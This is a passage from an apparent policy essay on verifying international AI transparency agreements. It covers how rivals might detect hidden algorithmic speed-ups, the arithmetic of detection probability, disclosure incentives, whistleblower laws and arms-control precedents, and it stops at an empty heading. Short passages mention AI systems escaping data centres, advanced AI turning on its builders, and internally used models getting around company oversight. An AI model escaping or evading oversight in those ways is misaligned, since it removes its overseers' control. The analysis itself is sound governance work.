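Inspectors might learn more by testing the new model. They could use chip logs or network taps to confirm that it came from the declared run, which would make it harder for the state to give them a weaker version. They could then give the model research problems and compare its results with those of earlier models. This could catch a large gain in the model's own abilities, but would probably miss a gain that came from how the laboratory combined thousands of copies of it.

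Even when a model is public, its improvement may not show clearly on tests. A commenter on *AI 2040* invented a case in which an Indian company publishes a paper on making its AI smoother to use. Academics feel that the model has also become cleverer, but standard benchmarks don't show it and the paper is too vague to reproduce. By the time the American testing institute has made any progress with the Indian regulators, several competitors have probably copied the technique. The commenter was arguing that governments would be bad at restricting algorithms, but the story also shows how slowly they might notice a better algorithm. In the scene, no outside academic has even used the model.

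Inspectors could also look for signs of a breakthrough in the laboratory's code. MIRI proposes that they check the code for every training run above 10²² operations against a list of approved techniques and count anything unlisted as evidence of forbidden research. A transparency regime could instead treat an unlisted technique as a reason to ask questions. An automated check might report that a run contained something new without revealing what it was. But the check could miss a breakthrough, because about two-thirds of innovations in the research MIRI cites needed fewer than 10²² operations for their experiments, and a new way of using a finished model might need no training at all.

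The most direct sign would be faster research. METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic, but only with the company's cooperation and internal data. Outsiders see mainly the models that laboratories release, and they don't know precisely how fast progress normally is. If efficiency normally improves twofold to sixfold a year, the gain over three months would be between 1.2-fold and 1.6-fold. If a laboratory that usually made a threefold gain in a year sped up fourfold, it would make that gain in three months, which should stand out. If it sped up only twofold, its three-month gain would be 1.7-fold, barely outside the normal range. Monitors could measure either gain only if they had access to the latest models.

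Once its AI systems can do much of the research, the laboratory might also give them computing power that used to serve customers. The data centre would look no busier overall, but logs that separate internal research from customer use would show the shift. This could have an innocent explanation, such as a loss of customers, so it would justify further questions but would not prove a breakthrough.

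Auditors inside the laboratory would have a better chance of noticing such changes. MIRI suggests placing a few in organisations that used to do advanced AI research, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They might notice that projects were finishing early, or that a team had suddenly stopped discussing its work with colleagues.

Monitors could also track leading researchers. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and guesses that without the best 500 researchers in the field, progress in algorithms might fall to a third of its current rate. Tracking these people is a promising way to find a covert project, because some of them would have to leave their usual jobs to work on it. It is much less useful in the scene, where everyone still works in the same building as before.

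Watching people also becomes less informative as AI does more of the research. MIRI assumed in its proposal that AI systems were not yet driving progress, and acknowledged that verification would be harder if they were. AI systems now do a growing share of the work at leading laboratories. A breakthrough made largely by AI systems could have fewer human witnesses, and so fewer potential whistleblowers.

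Sudden silence is a useful sign only if information had been coming out regularly. Flerov could learn from the missing uranium papers because journals had published such papers until then. AI companies already keep much of their best research secret for commercial reasons, so a few months without a publication may mean nothing. A cancelled interview or a late report would be more revealing if the agreement had set a regular timetable for both.

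Governments could at least start working on this problem before they have a treaty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would suit the scenario better than another method of counting chips.

### How long detection takes

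Another commenter on *AI 2040* thought espionage was over 70 per cent likely to uncover a covert project, but didn't say how soon. A 70 per cent chance of detection over two years is about 5 per cent a month. If it is spread over ten years, the monthly chance falls to about 1 per cent, and espionage would uncover only about 21 per cent of two-year projects before they finished.

The middle column of the table repeats the earlier calculation for monitors with a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing a hidden project. The last column gives the monthly chance they would need to catch 90 per cent of projects in time.

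| Time until the project's results are usable | Chance of noticing it in time, at 5% a month | Monthly chance needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99.8% | 2% |
| 24 months | 71% | 9% |
| 12 months | 46% | 17% |
| 6 months | 26% | 32% |
| 2 months | 10% | 68% |

Plan A looks fairly safe by this measure because its forecasters think a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Even poor monitoring would probably find it in that time. If efficiency improved 20-fold a year and the project only needed to close a 200-fold gap, that would take 21 months, and the chance of finding it would drop to 66 per cent. One of the forecasters says covert projects would be much more worrying if Plan A began deep into an intelligence explosion, when AI was already rapidly speeding up its own development.

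A fourfold speed-up in research would cut a 24-month project to six months, and the chance of noticing it in time from 71 to 26 per cent. To restore the 71 per cent chance, monitors would have to raise their monthly chance of noticing the project from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴). AI could help them read satellite images and company records more quickly, but it would do little to hurry an insider who was still deciding whether to talk.

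If the speed-up came halfway through, the first half of the work would take 12 months and the second half three. The monitors would have a 54 per cent overall chance of noticing the project, but 46 of those 54 percentage points come from the first year. If they hadn't noticed the project by the time it sped up, they would have only about a 14 per cent chance of catching it before it finished.

The rival also needs time to respond. If it takes three months to confirm a warning and act on it, the monitors must notice a 24-month project within 21 months, and they would have a 66 per cent chance of doing so. They must notice a six-month project within three months, and their chance would be only 14 per cent. A two-month project would be over before the rival could respond, however good the monitoring was.

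Using several independent sources of evidence would make a hidden project more likely to be noticed. Three sources that each had a 5 per cent chance per month of detecting a project would together detect 60 per cent of six-month projects, and six would detect 84 per cent. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies all depend to some extent on the people who know about the project. If those people are few and loyal, all three are likely to fail together.

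The calculation also assumes that a project that has escaped notice for a year is as likely as ever to be found in the next month. That may be too optimistic. Suppose that monitors have a 10 per cent monthly chance of noticing each of half of all hidden projects and no chance of noticing the other half. Their average chance in the first month is still 5 per cent, but after 24 months they would have found only 46 per cent of the projects, rather than 71 per cent, and they would never find more than half.

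A breakthrough at a declared site could leave a rival the least time to respond, because the laboratory can use all the computing power it has already declared and doesn't have to gather chips in secret. Monitors also have much less to see, so a 5 per cent monthly chance of detection is probably too high. Even at that rate, if the government in the scene could turn its speed-up into a decisive advantage within six months, its rival would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding out in time.

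## Rules and rewards that could make disclosure the better choice

If monitors have only a one-in-four chance of noticing the laboratory's speed-up in time, the regime also has to make the laboratory's government more willing to report it. Negotiators can try in advance to change any of the four terms in the compliance condition: the surplus a cheater stands to lose (S), the prize it could win (W), its chance of success before the rival can react (λ) and the detection probability (τ). In the earlier example, a fourfold speed-up raised the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 14 to 74 per cent.

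### Making silence informative

A seller who can prove that a product is good will usually do so, even if no law requires it. Buyers then assume that a seller who offers no proof has a worse product, so a seller whose product is only slightly worse gains by proving its quality too. This continues until only the seller of the worst product stays silent, and buyers can infer its quality from that silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this unravelling result in 1981, as *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) recounts.

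A state under a transparency regime usually wants to look less advanced than it is, so the least advanced states would disclose first. Suppose a laboratory may be working at one, two, three or four times its old speed, each equally likely, and its government can prove which. If every government kept quiet, the rival would assume the average, 2.5. Governments whose laboratories work at once or twice the old speed would therefore prove it, to avoid being thought faster. The rival would then assume an average of 3.5 for those still silent, so a government at three times the old speed would also come forward. After that, the rival could infer that any government still silent had a laboratory working at four times its old speed.

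This works only if the rival is sure that the government knows its laboratory's speed. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can fail when a silent party might simply have no information. In the example, suppose half of all governments have never measured their laboratories' speed and can't prove that they haven't. A rival that sees silence would then estimate a speed of about 2.8 times the old one, so governments at three and four times the old speed do better to say nothing. If only a tenth haven't measured it, the estimate rises to about 3.5, and only a government at four times the old speed does better to stay silent. A regime should therefore make laboratories measure their speed on fixed dates, so that few governments can plausibly say they don't know it.

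Each laboratory should also start recording these measurements on the day the agreement takes effect, before anyone has a reason to discard the records. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) analyses sellers who can hide bad early results by pretending that their trading record began later than it did. A laboratory could similarly hide an earlier, slower period by claiming that it had only just begun to keep records. Its work would then look fast but steady.

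Economists have known since the early 1980s that unravelling is incomplete when disclosure is costly, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a setting in which any cost of certification, however small, rules out full disclosure. For an AI laboratory, the cost is largely that of exposing the secrets in its records. An honest government with no breakthrough may therefore stay silent too, which makes it harder to detect a government that is hiding one.

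Governments could also report late. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, a party with timestamped bad news reveals it only once it is too old to change what others believe about the present. A government might likewise admit in December to a speed-up it measured in March, after its rival has already guessed it. A deadline counted from the date of measurement would at least make the delay a violation.

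Automatic records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on the government's willingness to speak. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough in a given period. If a state always conceals its breakthroughs, silence is equally likely with or without one, so the chance given silence is still 10 per cent. But suppose automatic records go straight to a joint secretariat and expose 80 per cent of breakthroughs. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 contain a breakthrough, and the records miss 20 of them. That leaves 920 quiet periods, 20 of which contain a breakthrough, so the chance given silence falls to about 2 per cent.

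In the compliance condition, this raises τ. But an 80 per cent chance of exposure is optimistic for a speed-up that leaves compute use unchanged. If the records exposed only 20 per cent of breakthroughs, silence would lower the chance that one had occurred only to 8 per cent. The average exposure rate may also mislead. If the records caught every new training method but no new way of using finished models, a year in which they revealed nothing would be reassuring about training methods but would provide no evidence about new uses of finished models.

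### Reporting what a laboratory expects

Even an honest laboratory may not realise until late that it has sped up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering. On 26 October 2026 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that it had already identified one late. On 10 November it disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research, a decision it attributed to its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not to anything its existing models had done.

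Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) permits this. One way to meet the threshold is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling.

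Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, and the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. A year at double the rate would bring roughly an 81-fold improvement. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which may speed up progress much less. A treaty would need to make the same distinction. Otherwise, the government in the scene could report that its researchers work four times as fast and deny that AI capabilities are improving any faster.

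A duty to report expected progress lowers λ, since the rival can start to respond before the fast work begins. In the example, a twofold speed-up gives a λ of about 0.19, and a detection probability of 32 per cent is enough to deter hiding. At a fourfold speed-up, deterrence requires 74 per cent. A duty that applies before the first doubling therefore takes effect while there is less to gain from lying. The EU's AI Act already has a modest rule of this kind, under which a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross a compute threshold, even if training hasn't reached it.

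Compute, however, is much easier to forecast than the pace of research. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. On 9 November, the day before the announcement, it published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and did not consider the threshold met. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had used METR's public report four days earlier to conclude that the company had probably crossed the threshold already. Informed people can evidently disagree about such a threshold without anyone lying, which would give a government plenty of room to delay.

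Anthropic also had an unusual reason to be frank, since a company that misleads investors about a known risk can face lawsuits. Governments lack this incentive because they don't have to issue a prospectus for their AI programmes.

Early reports would include many false alarms. Suppose a breakthrough follows within a year in 10 per cent of cases, and that laboratories forecast a doubling in 80 per cent of those cases and 30 per cent of the others. Only about 23 per cent of the forecasts would be right. That error rate is tolerable if a report leads to questions and closer monitoring, but dangerous if a rival treats every report as grounds for sabotage. Anthropic plans a mild response. It intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security research, and publish reports for outside experts to review.

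If a treaty copied Anthropic's threshold today, one of the leading American companies would already be over it. Negotiators would need to add higher thresholds, because otherwise only the first report would be useful. Anthropic suggests adding lower ones too, with less demanding duties.

### Sharing the methods and the gains

Another approach is to make a breakthrough less valuable to whoever has it. Plan A takes this furthest with what it calls total research transparency. Laboratories would open nearly all their research to the public and the other government, and anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centres to run experiments on the newest models.

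Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained the reasoning in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). If laboratories do their research openly and avoid a sudden explosion of progress, other companies and countries will catch up without a separate programme to help them. Laboratories would also have less reason to race for new methods, because competitors would see those methods at once. Openness therefore lowers W in the compliance condition, and it has more potential than any other measure considered here. If it cut W from 9 to 7 in the example, the detection probability needed after a fourfold speed-up would fall from 74 to 22 per cent.

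It is less clear whether openness lowers W for a state that cheats. A leader that has published its methods would have only its newest secret to exploit, so its W would fall. But a trailing state can read everything the leader publishes, reach the same level, and then conceal its own next discovery, so its W may well rise.

The forecasters guess, very roughly, that 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak under total research transparency. They think 47 per cent would still leak if researchers and auditors worked inside guarded sites and only redacted reports were released, largely because people who go home remember what they learned. If nobody could leave or send information out, the figure might be 14 per cent. They still prefer total transparency because they worry more about badly informed regulation than about covert projects.

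Publication is also permanent. One of Plan A's principles is that states should be able to reverse what happened under the deal, so Kokotajlo would have them destroy any data centres built since it began if it collapses. But they could not withdraw a published algorithm. People could use it to improve models whose weights are already public, and some of them might want help with a biological weapon. The plan's restrictions on new algorithms would reduce this danger but not remove it, and they might not cover a surprising discovery. A regime could reasonably exempt certain findings from publication, but a government could then use the exemption as a pretext for hiding others.

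The political objection is that the leader loses most. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the front, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing, and verification cannot help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. This seems right about the present. *Introducing Plan A* itself explains China's consent partly by saying that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

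Kokotajlo answers that the leader has its own reasons to want a deal. He thinks that, under current conditions, advanced AI would more likely than not turn on the people who built it. He also thinks it could let an American president or a few executives take power at home, which nuclear weapons never made easy. A government that believed this would put a much lower value on W, since winning might mean losing control of its AI or losing its democracy. But a government whose scientists had just reported a success would probably be less inclined to believe it.

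Plan A's supporters don't expect it to happen. Friedman reports that individual forecasters give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, and that their own analysis finds about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

States could share the gains from AI without sharing the methods. Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and part of the wealth those systems create. This raises S, because a state that cheats and wrecks the deal loses its share. If S rose from 2 to 3 in the example, the detection probability needed after the speed-up would fall from 74 to 32 per cent. The forecasters expect the economy to be growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, which would make such payments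 easy. If growth were ordinary, states would have far less to offer.

A pledge to share later is weak because a state with a decisive advantage could break it without being punished. Benefits that arrive regularly are better. Friedman, although sceptical of Plan A, thinks that conditional relief from export controls could be worthwhile. The United States could, for example, license a certain number of chips for each quarter in which China's reports were complete. This would work like the licence fee in Kim and Poggi's model of innovation races, except that the trailing state would receive the benefit. An American laboratory with a breakthrough would need a different reward, and it's hard to think of anything China could offer that would compare with a decisive lead.

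### Protecting a state that declares

A state may be willing to give up its lead but still fear that declaring it will bring an attack. If declaring carries a one-in-five chance of an attack that ends the deal, the reward for honesty in the example falls from 2 to 1.6. After a fourfold speed-up, no detection probability is then high enough to make the state comply. A promise not to attack declared sites would be meant to keep that reward intact.

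India and Pakistan have had an agreement of this kind since 1988. Each promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, including years when they were fighting or close to war. Each government has some reason to list a site, because it can hardly blame the other for attacking one it left off. But neither country expected the other to gain a decisive advantage from its reactors within months. Both also soon had nuclear weapons, which give them a stronger reason for restraint than the agreement does.

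The rival government in the scene would find the promise harder to keep, because its position worsens with each week it waits. Negotiators could combine the promise with a temporary standstill. For, say, 90 days after a declaration, the laboratory would stop using the new system for AI research, and the rival would not commit sabotage or expand its own programme. This would lower λ by stopping the hidden clock while the two governments talked. The laboratory would also lose about a year's work at its old pace, so a government might delay declaring until it had finished the work it most wanted done. Inspectors would have to confirm that a model at a busy data centre was answering customers and not designing its successor.

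The nuclear powers tried a standstill when they stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests in a little over two months, so it must have been preparing them during the moratorium. In a 90-day AI standstill, researchers could likewise keep thinking and write code to run as soon as it ended.

Leniency could encourage a state that has already hidden a breakthrough to disclose it. If the penalty for admitting six months of concealment is as heavy as the penalty for being caught, a government with a good chance of escaping notice will keep hiding. Suppose the government has a 25 per cent chance of being exposed and would then lose the whole surplus of 2, so its expected loss from staying silent is 0.5. If it would lose 0.2 by admitting the concealment, it should confess unless it expects to gain more than 0.3 from keeping the secret.

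Several countries have made late declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2003, years after joining, Albania declared about 16 tonnes of chemical agent left over from the communist era. It received American help to destroy the stock and was not punished. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new authorities declared mustard-gas shells that he had left out of the original declaration. In the nuclear field, South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without reporting it. The agency's board expressed serious concern but didn't refer the case to the UN Security Council.

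These confessions were unusually easy to make, because each government could blame a previous regime or its own scientists, and none of the hidden material would have changed the balance of power. Syria is a less encouraging case. It joined the Convention under threat of attack in 2013, then repeatedly amended its declaration as inspectors found problems with it. The inspectors never accepted the declaration as complete while Bashar al-Assad was in power. Late declarations apparently earn trust only when they give inspectors new information, and otherwise lose it.

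Leniency also makes hiding a breakthrough less risky. A government could conceal one, see whether it led anywhere, and confess if it didn't. Leniency should therefore shrink with time, perhaps from full forgiveness in the first month to none after six, and shouldn't cover a government that has lied in answer to a direct question. Competition authorities often let the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess escape a fine, which works well because each member fears that another will confess first. A state hiding a breakthrough may have no such partner to fear, though its own staff could expose it.

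### Protecting people who report

Suppose 200 people know about a hidden speed-up, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per month of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it within six months is about 70 per cent. If legal protection doubles each person's monthly chance, that rises to 91 per cent. If only 20 people know, the same protection raises it from 11 to 21 per cent. Protecting staff therefore raises τ, but it does so most for projects that were already hard to keep secret. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is not quite true of colleagues who share an office and a loyalty.

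California's SB 53 is the most developed American law on the subject. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so it covers unreleased models too. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the summaries are due every three months or at another reasonable interval. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, but not outside evaluators, who may see as much as anyone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the law does not clearly define which employees are protected, and notes that companies have no duty to report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

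New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). They add quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that match California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Developers' published safety frameworks must also address the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers in New York have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but that the Act lacks California's whistleblower protections.

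The EU AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes can fall outside the rules if it isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own researchers might try to use that exception. The EU goes further than New York in protecting whistleblowers. Its directive on people who report breaches of EU law has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees.

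All three laws are about danger, and a fourfold speed-up in research doesn't necessarily count as a danger under them. A company could file an accurate summary concluding that its internal models posed little catastrophic risk without mentioning how fast its research was going. Even a summary that mentioned the speed-up could arrive nearly three months late, and it would go to the company's own regulator, which has no duty to tell a foreign government.

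None of these laws binds a state's own secret project. California and New York regulate private developers, and the EU Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In most countries, telling a rival's inspectors about such a project would be espionage. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him. Although Israel was breaking no treaty, an employee thinking of exposing a covert AI project would probably conclude from his case that they too risked prison.

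A regime could require its members to legalize reporting violations to the joint secretariat. There is precedent for requiring legislation, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges members to write its prohibitions into their criminal law. Other members could offer asylum to people who reported violations, though the state they left would call them paid spies, and some might be. Inspectors could give more practical protection by interviewing every senior researcher in private on a fixed timetable, so that anyone who reported a violation would be hard to identify. These measures would help little in a country where the security services disregard the law, and a government could staff a covert project with people it trusted.

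The table sets out which term of the compliance condition each measure changes and how the measure could fail.

| Measure | Term it changes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled measurements and automatic records | Raises the detection probability (τ) | The records miss an unforeseen kind of breakthrough, or proof of innocence gives away too many secrets |
| Duty to report expected progress | Lowers the chance of success before the rival reacts (λ) | Nobody can check a forecast, and false alarms become routine |
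| Open research | Lowers the prize (W), at least for the leader | The leader refuses, or covert projects and terrorists use what it publishes |
| Shared benefits | Raises the surplus from the deal (S) | The winner breaks its promise, or has nothing to gain from the trailing side |
| Promise not to attack declared sites | Keeps the surplus (S) from shrinking when a state declares | The rival is too frightened to keep it |
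| Temporary standstill | Lowers λ while governments talk | Research continues out of sight, or the leader delays declaring |
| Leniency for late declarations | Reduces the part of S that a state loses by confessing | States hide first and confess only if the project disappoints |
| Protection for staff who report | Raises τ | Few people know, or national security law overrides the protection |

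## What happens after a violation is found or suspected

Some governments will hide a breakthrough even if the rules reward disclosure, and their rivals will catch some of them. "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article by Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, dealt with what happens once a violation is discovered. Negotiators were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé pointed out that a government thinking of cheating considers whether anyone will punish it, as well as whether it will be caught. He had studied the same problem for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

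Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* Restorative measures return the military balance to what it would have been without the agreement. Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than it would have been without the agreement. A cheater who expects only restorative measures can reason, in Iklé's phrase, "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it gains if it goes undetected and ends up no worse off than without the agreement if it is caught.

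Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a state if nobody notices. If detection puts both sides back where they started, the state gains on average from cheating at any detection probability below 100 per cent. If the response leaves the state 5 worse off than before it cheated, it loses on average once the detection probability exceeds about 67 per cent.

Iklé doubted that democracies would sustain even restorative responses for long. The public forgets quickly, and the injured government may not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that has already succeeded. Punishment also hurts the country that imposes it, which has to spend more on defence and risk an arms race. If that country leaves a transparency regime in protest, it can also no longer see into its rival's laboratories.

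### Detecting a violation in time

In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave the Senate what became the usual American definition of effective verification. Under this definition, verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant treaty violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This standard allows for small violations but leaves little time to detect large ones.

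The standard suits missiles, which take years to deploy, but not AI models, because a two-terabyte model can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. Daley therefore wants a rapid way to challenge a suspicious training run while it is still running.

Plan A would make copying a model harder. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres with so little outgoing bandwidth that sending out a model would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices. These measures are meant to stop AI systems from escaping, but they would also hinder a government that wanted to save a copy, provided its rival's auditors watched the exits too.

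A rival could also try to deny the cheater the chips it would need to run a saved copy of the model at scale. Closing the cheater's data centres would remove most of the benefit until it found somewhere else to run the model. No comparable measure works against an algorithmic insight, because the people who know it can't unlearn it.

### Why a state may keep quiet about cheating

A government that detects a violation may keep it secret. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. Publishing the evidence can expose the spy or intercept that produced it. Publicity can also encourage more cheating, because other governments may conclude that everyone else is breaking the rules too.

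The dispute over the INF Treaty shows the first problem. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) notes, however, that the American compliance report described the types of information given to Moscow but not the details. Russia kept denying the charge. By February 2017 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

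Carnegie and Carson suggest giving intelligence to an international body that can keep it confidential. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains the most detailed draft of an AI treaty, but the technical body it proposes would struggle to keep intelligence confidential. The body would protect whistleblowers' identities and receive tips from intelligence agencies. However, the same article of the treaty requires it to pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. An American tip about a Chinese laboratory would therefore go to Beijing. The drafters would have to resolve this before any intelligence agency used the channel.

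Evidence from the treaty's own monitoring is easier to use. As Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, a government can show such evidence to allies and adversaries without revealing its intelligence sources. If a spy told the rival about the fourfold speed-up, the rival could ask inspectors to examine the right logs and base its accusation on those. However, an unusually precise request could reveal that there was a spy in the laboratory.

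### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because one further inland could also help to guide interceptors. This radar was hundreds of kilometres from the border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted.

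The two governments had a joint commission for such disputes, but no neutral judge. The Soviet side made counter-accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 it let some members of Congress visit the unfinished building. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, did not admit to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty until October 1989, more than six years after the satellite found it.

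Verification worked by Nitze's standard, because the United States found the radar long before it could operate, and it never became operational. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed the radar among the most serious Soviet violations and treated it as militarily significant, while others thought it would have contributed little to shooting down American missiles.

The United States detected the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet Union didn't admit until 1989 that it violated the ABM Treaty. Washington protested but stayed in the treaty, and the two sides concluded the INF Treaty in the meantime. Egel and Vaynman take this as evidence that cheating need not end cooperation. That seems right for an unfinished radar, which gave Washington years to argue. A concealed AI breakthrough may leave less time to respond, because a laboratory working at four times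 its old speed would do 24 years' work in those six years.

### Iran and the one-year warning

On 25 September 2009, the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said they had known about the site for several years. Iran had declared the site in a letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency four days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the site was no longer secret.

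The three governments had found the plant before it held any working centrifuges, about as early as anyone could reasonably hope. Iran opened it anyway and began enriching uranium there a little over two years later. Early detection had given other governments time to act, but Iran was willing to endure any response they had available.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to guarantee enough time to respond to a violation. American officials estimated that before the deal, Iran was two or three months from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The deal aimed to lengthen this breakout time to at least a year, mainly by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Turning the uranium into a weapon would have taken longer. A regime that only requires reports has no such limits to control breakout time, and an AI breakthrough could shorten it without anyone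 installing new equipment.

The deal also limited disputes over Iran's refusal to let inspectors into a suspicious site to 24 days. A commission of eight members could settle the dispute with five votes, so the United States, the three European governments and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. This kept a suspect from blocking its own inspection, but only while those five voted together. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the Europeans had only four of the five votes they needed.

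The penalty, known as snapback, reversed the usual effect of a veto in the UN Security Council. Once a member of the Iran nuclear deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could block that vote, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran.

Iran began exceeding the nuclear deal's limits in July 2019 and blamed the American withdrawal. Britain, France and Germany hoped to save the deal, so they delayed restoring sanctions, much as Iklé would have predicted. By 2024 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for a bomb in a week or two. The Europeans triggered snapback, a process designed to restore UN sanctions in 30 days, only on 28 August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and about three weeks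 before the power to restore them expired. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks damaged the plants, but they also left outsiders knowing less about the material that worried them most, because Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites and the International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

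### Inspections with deadlines

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, shortens these timetables. It goes much further than a transparency regime, because it would ban large training runs and research towards superintelligence, but a transparency regime could borrow its procedures. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation isn't good enough, the accuser can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice.

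The host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. That is quick by arms control standards, but sending out a model takes only 27 minutes.

A more serious problem is who orders the inspection. The treaty's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues require it to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own laboratory. The draft also gives the Council no deadline to decide. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. A two-member council can't copy this rule, but the two countries could give each other an automatic right to a fixed number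 of inspections.

The draft caps inspections at 20 a year in any one country. Inspections of innocent sites would expose some secrets and use up part of that allowance, which seems tolerable. The greater danger may be that governments never use their right to request inspections. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though several have accused others of cheating. A regime could make a mistaken challenge less embarrassing by making some of these visits routine.

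### Pausing the suspect work

A laboratory with a speed-up keeps extending its lead while inspectors gather evidence. A pause would stop this, and could start within hours if the two sides had agreed on one beforehand. MIRI's draft lets the technical body halt a training run that shows worrying capabilities, subject to either government's veto. It also requires inspectors from each side to approve runs above 10²² operations before they begin. Neither power clearly covers the laboratory in the scene, which has finished training and gets its speed-up from using the model.

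A transparency regime would need to pause that use as well, and could borrow the idea behind snapback. The pause would begin when a government made a formal challenge and continue unless a panel lifted it. The suspect, which gains from delay under most procedures, would then want a quick decision.

If a challenge pauses work at the suspected laboratory, a trailing state could use challenges to slow the leader. Twenty challenges in a year, each pausing the same laboratory for ten days, would stop its work for 200 days. One remedy is to make the challenger pause a comparable laboratory of its own for the same length of time. This would discourage frivolous challenges, but a state with a slower laboratory would still lose less work from each pause.

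### Penalties fixed in advance

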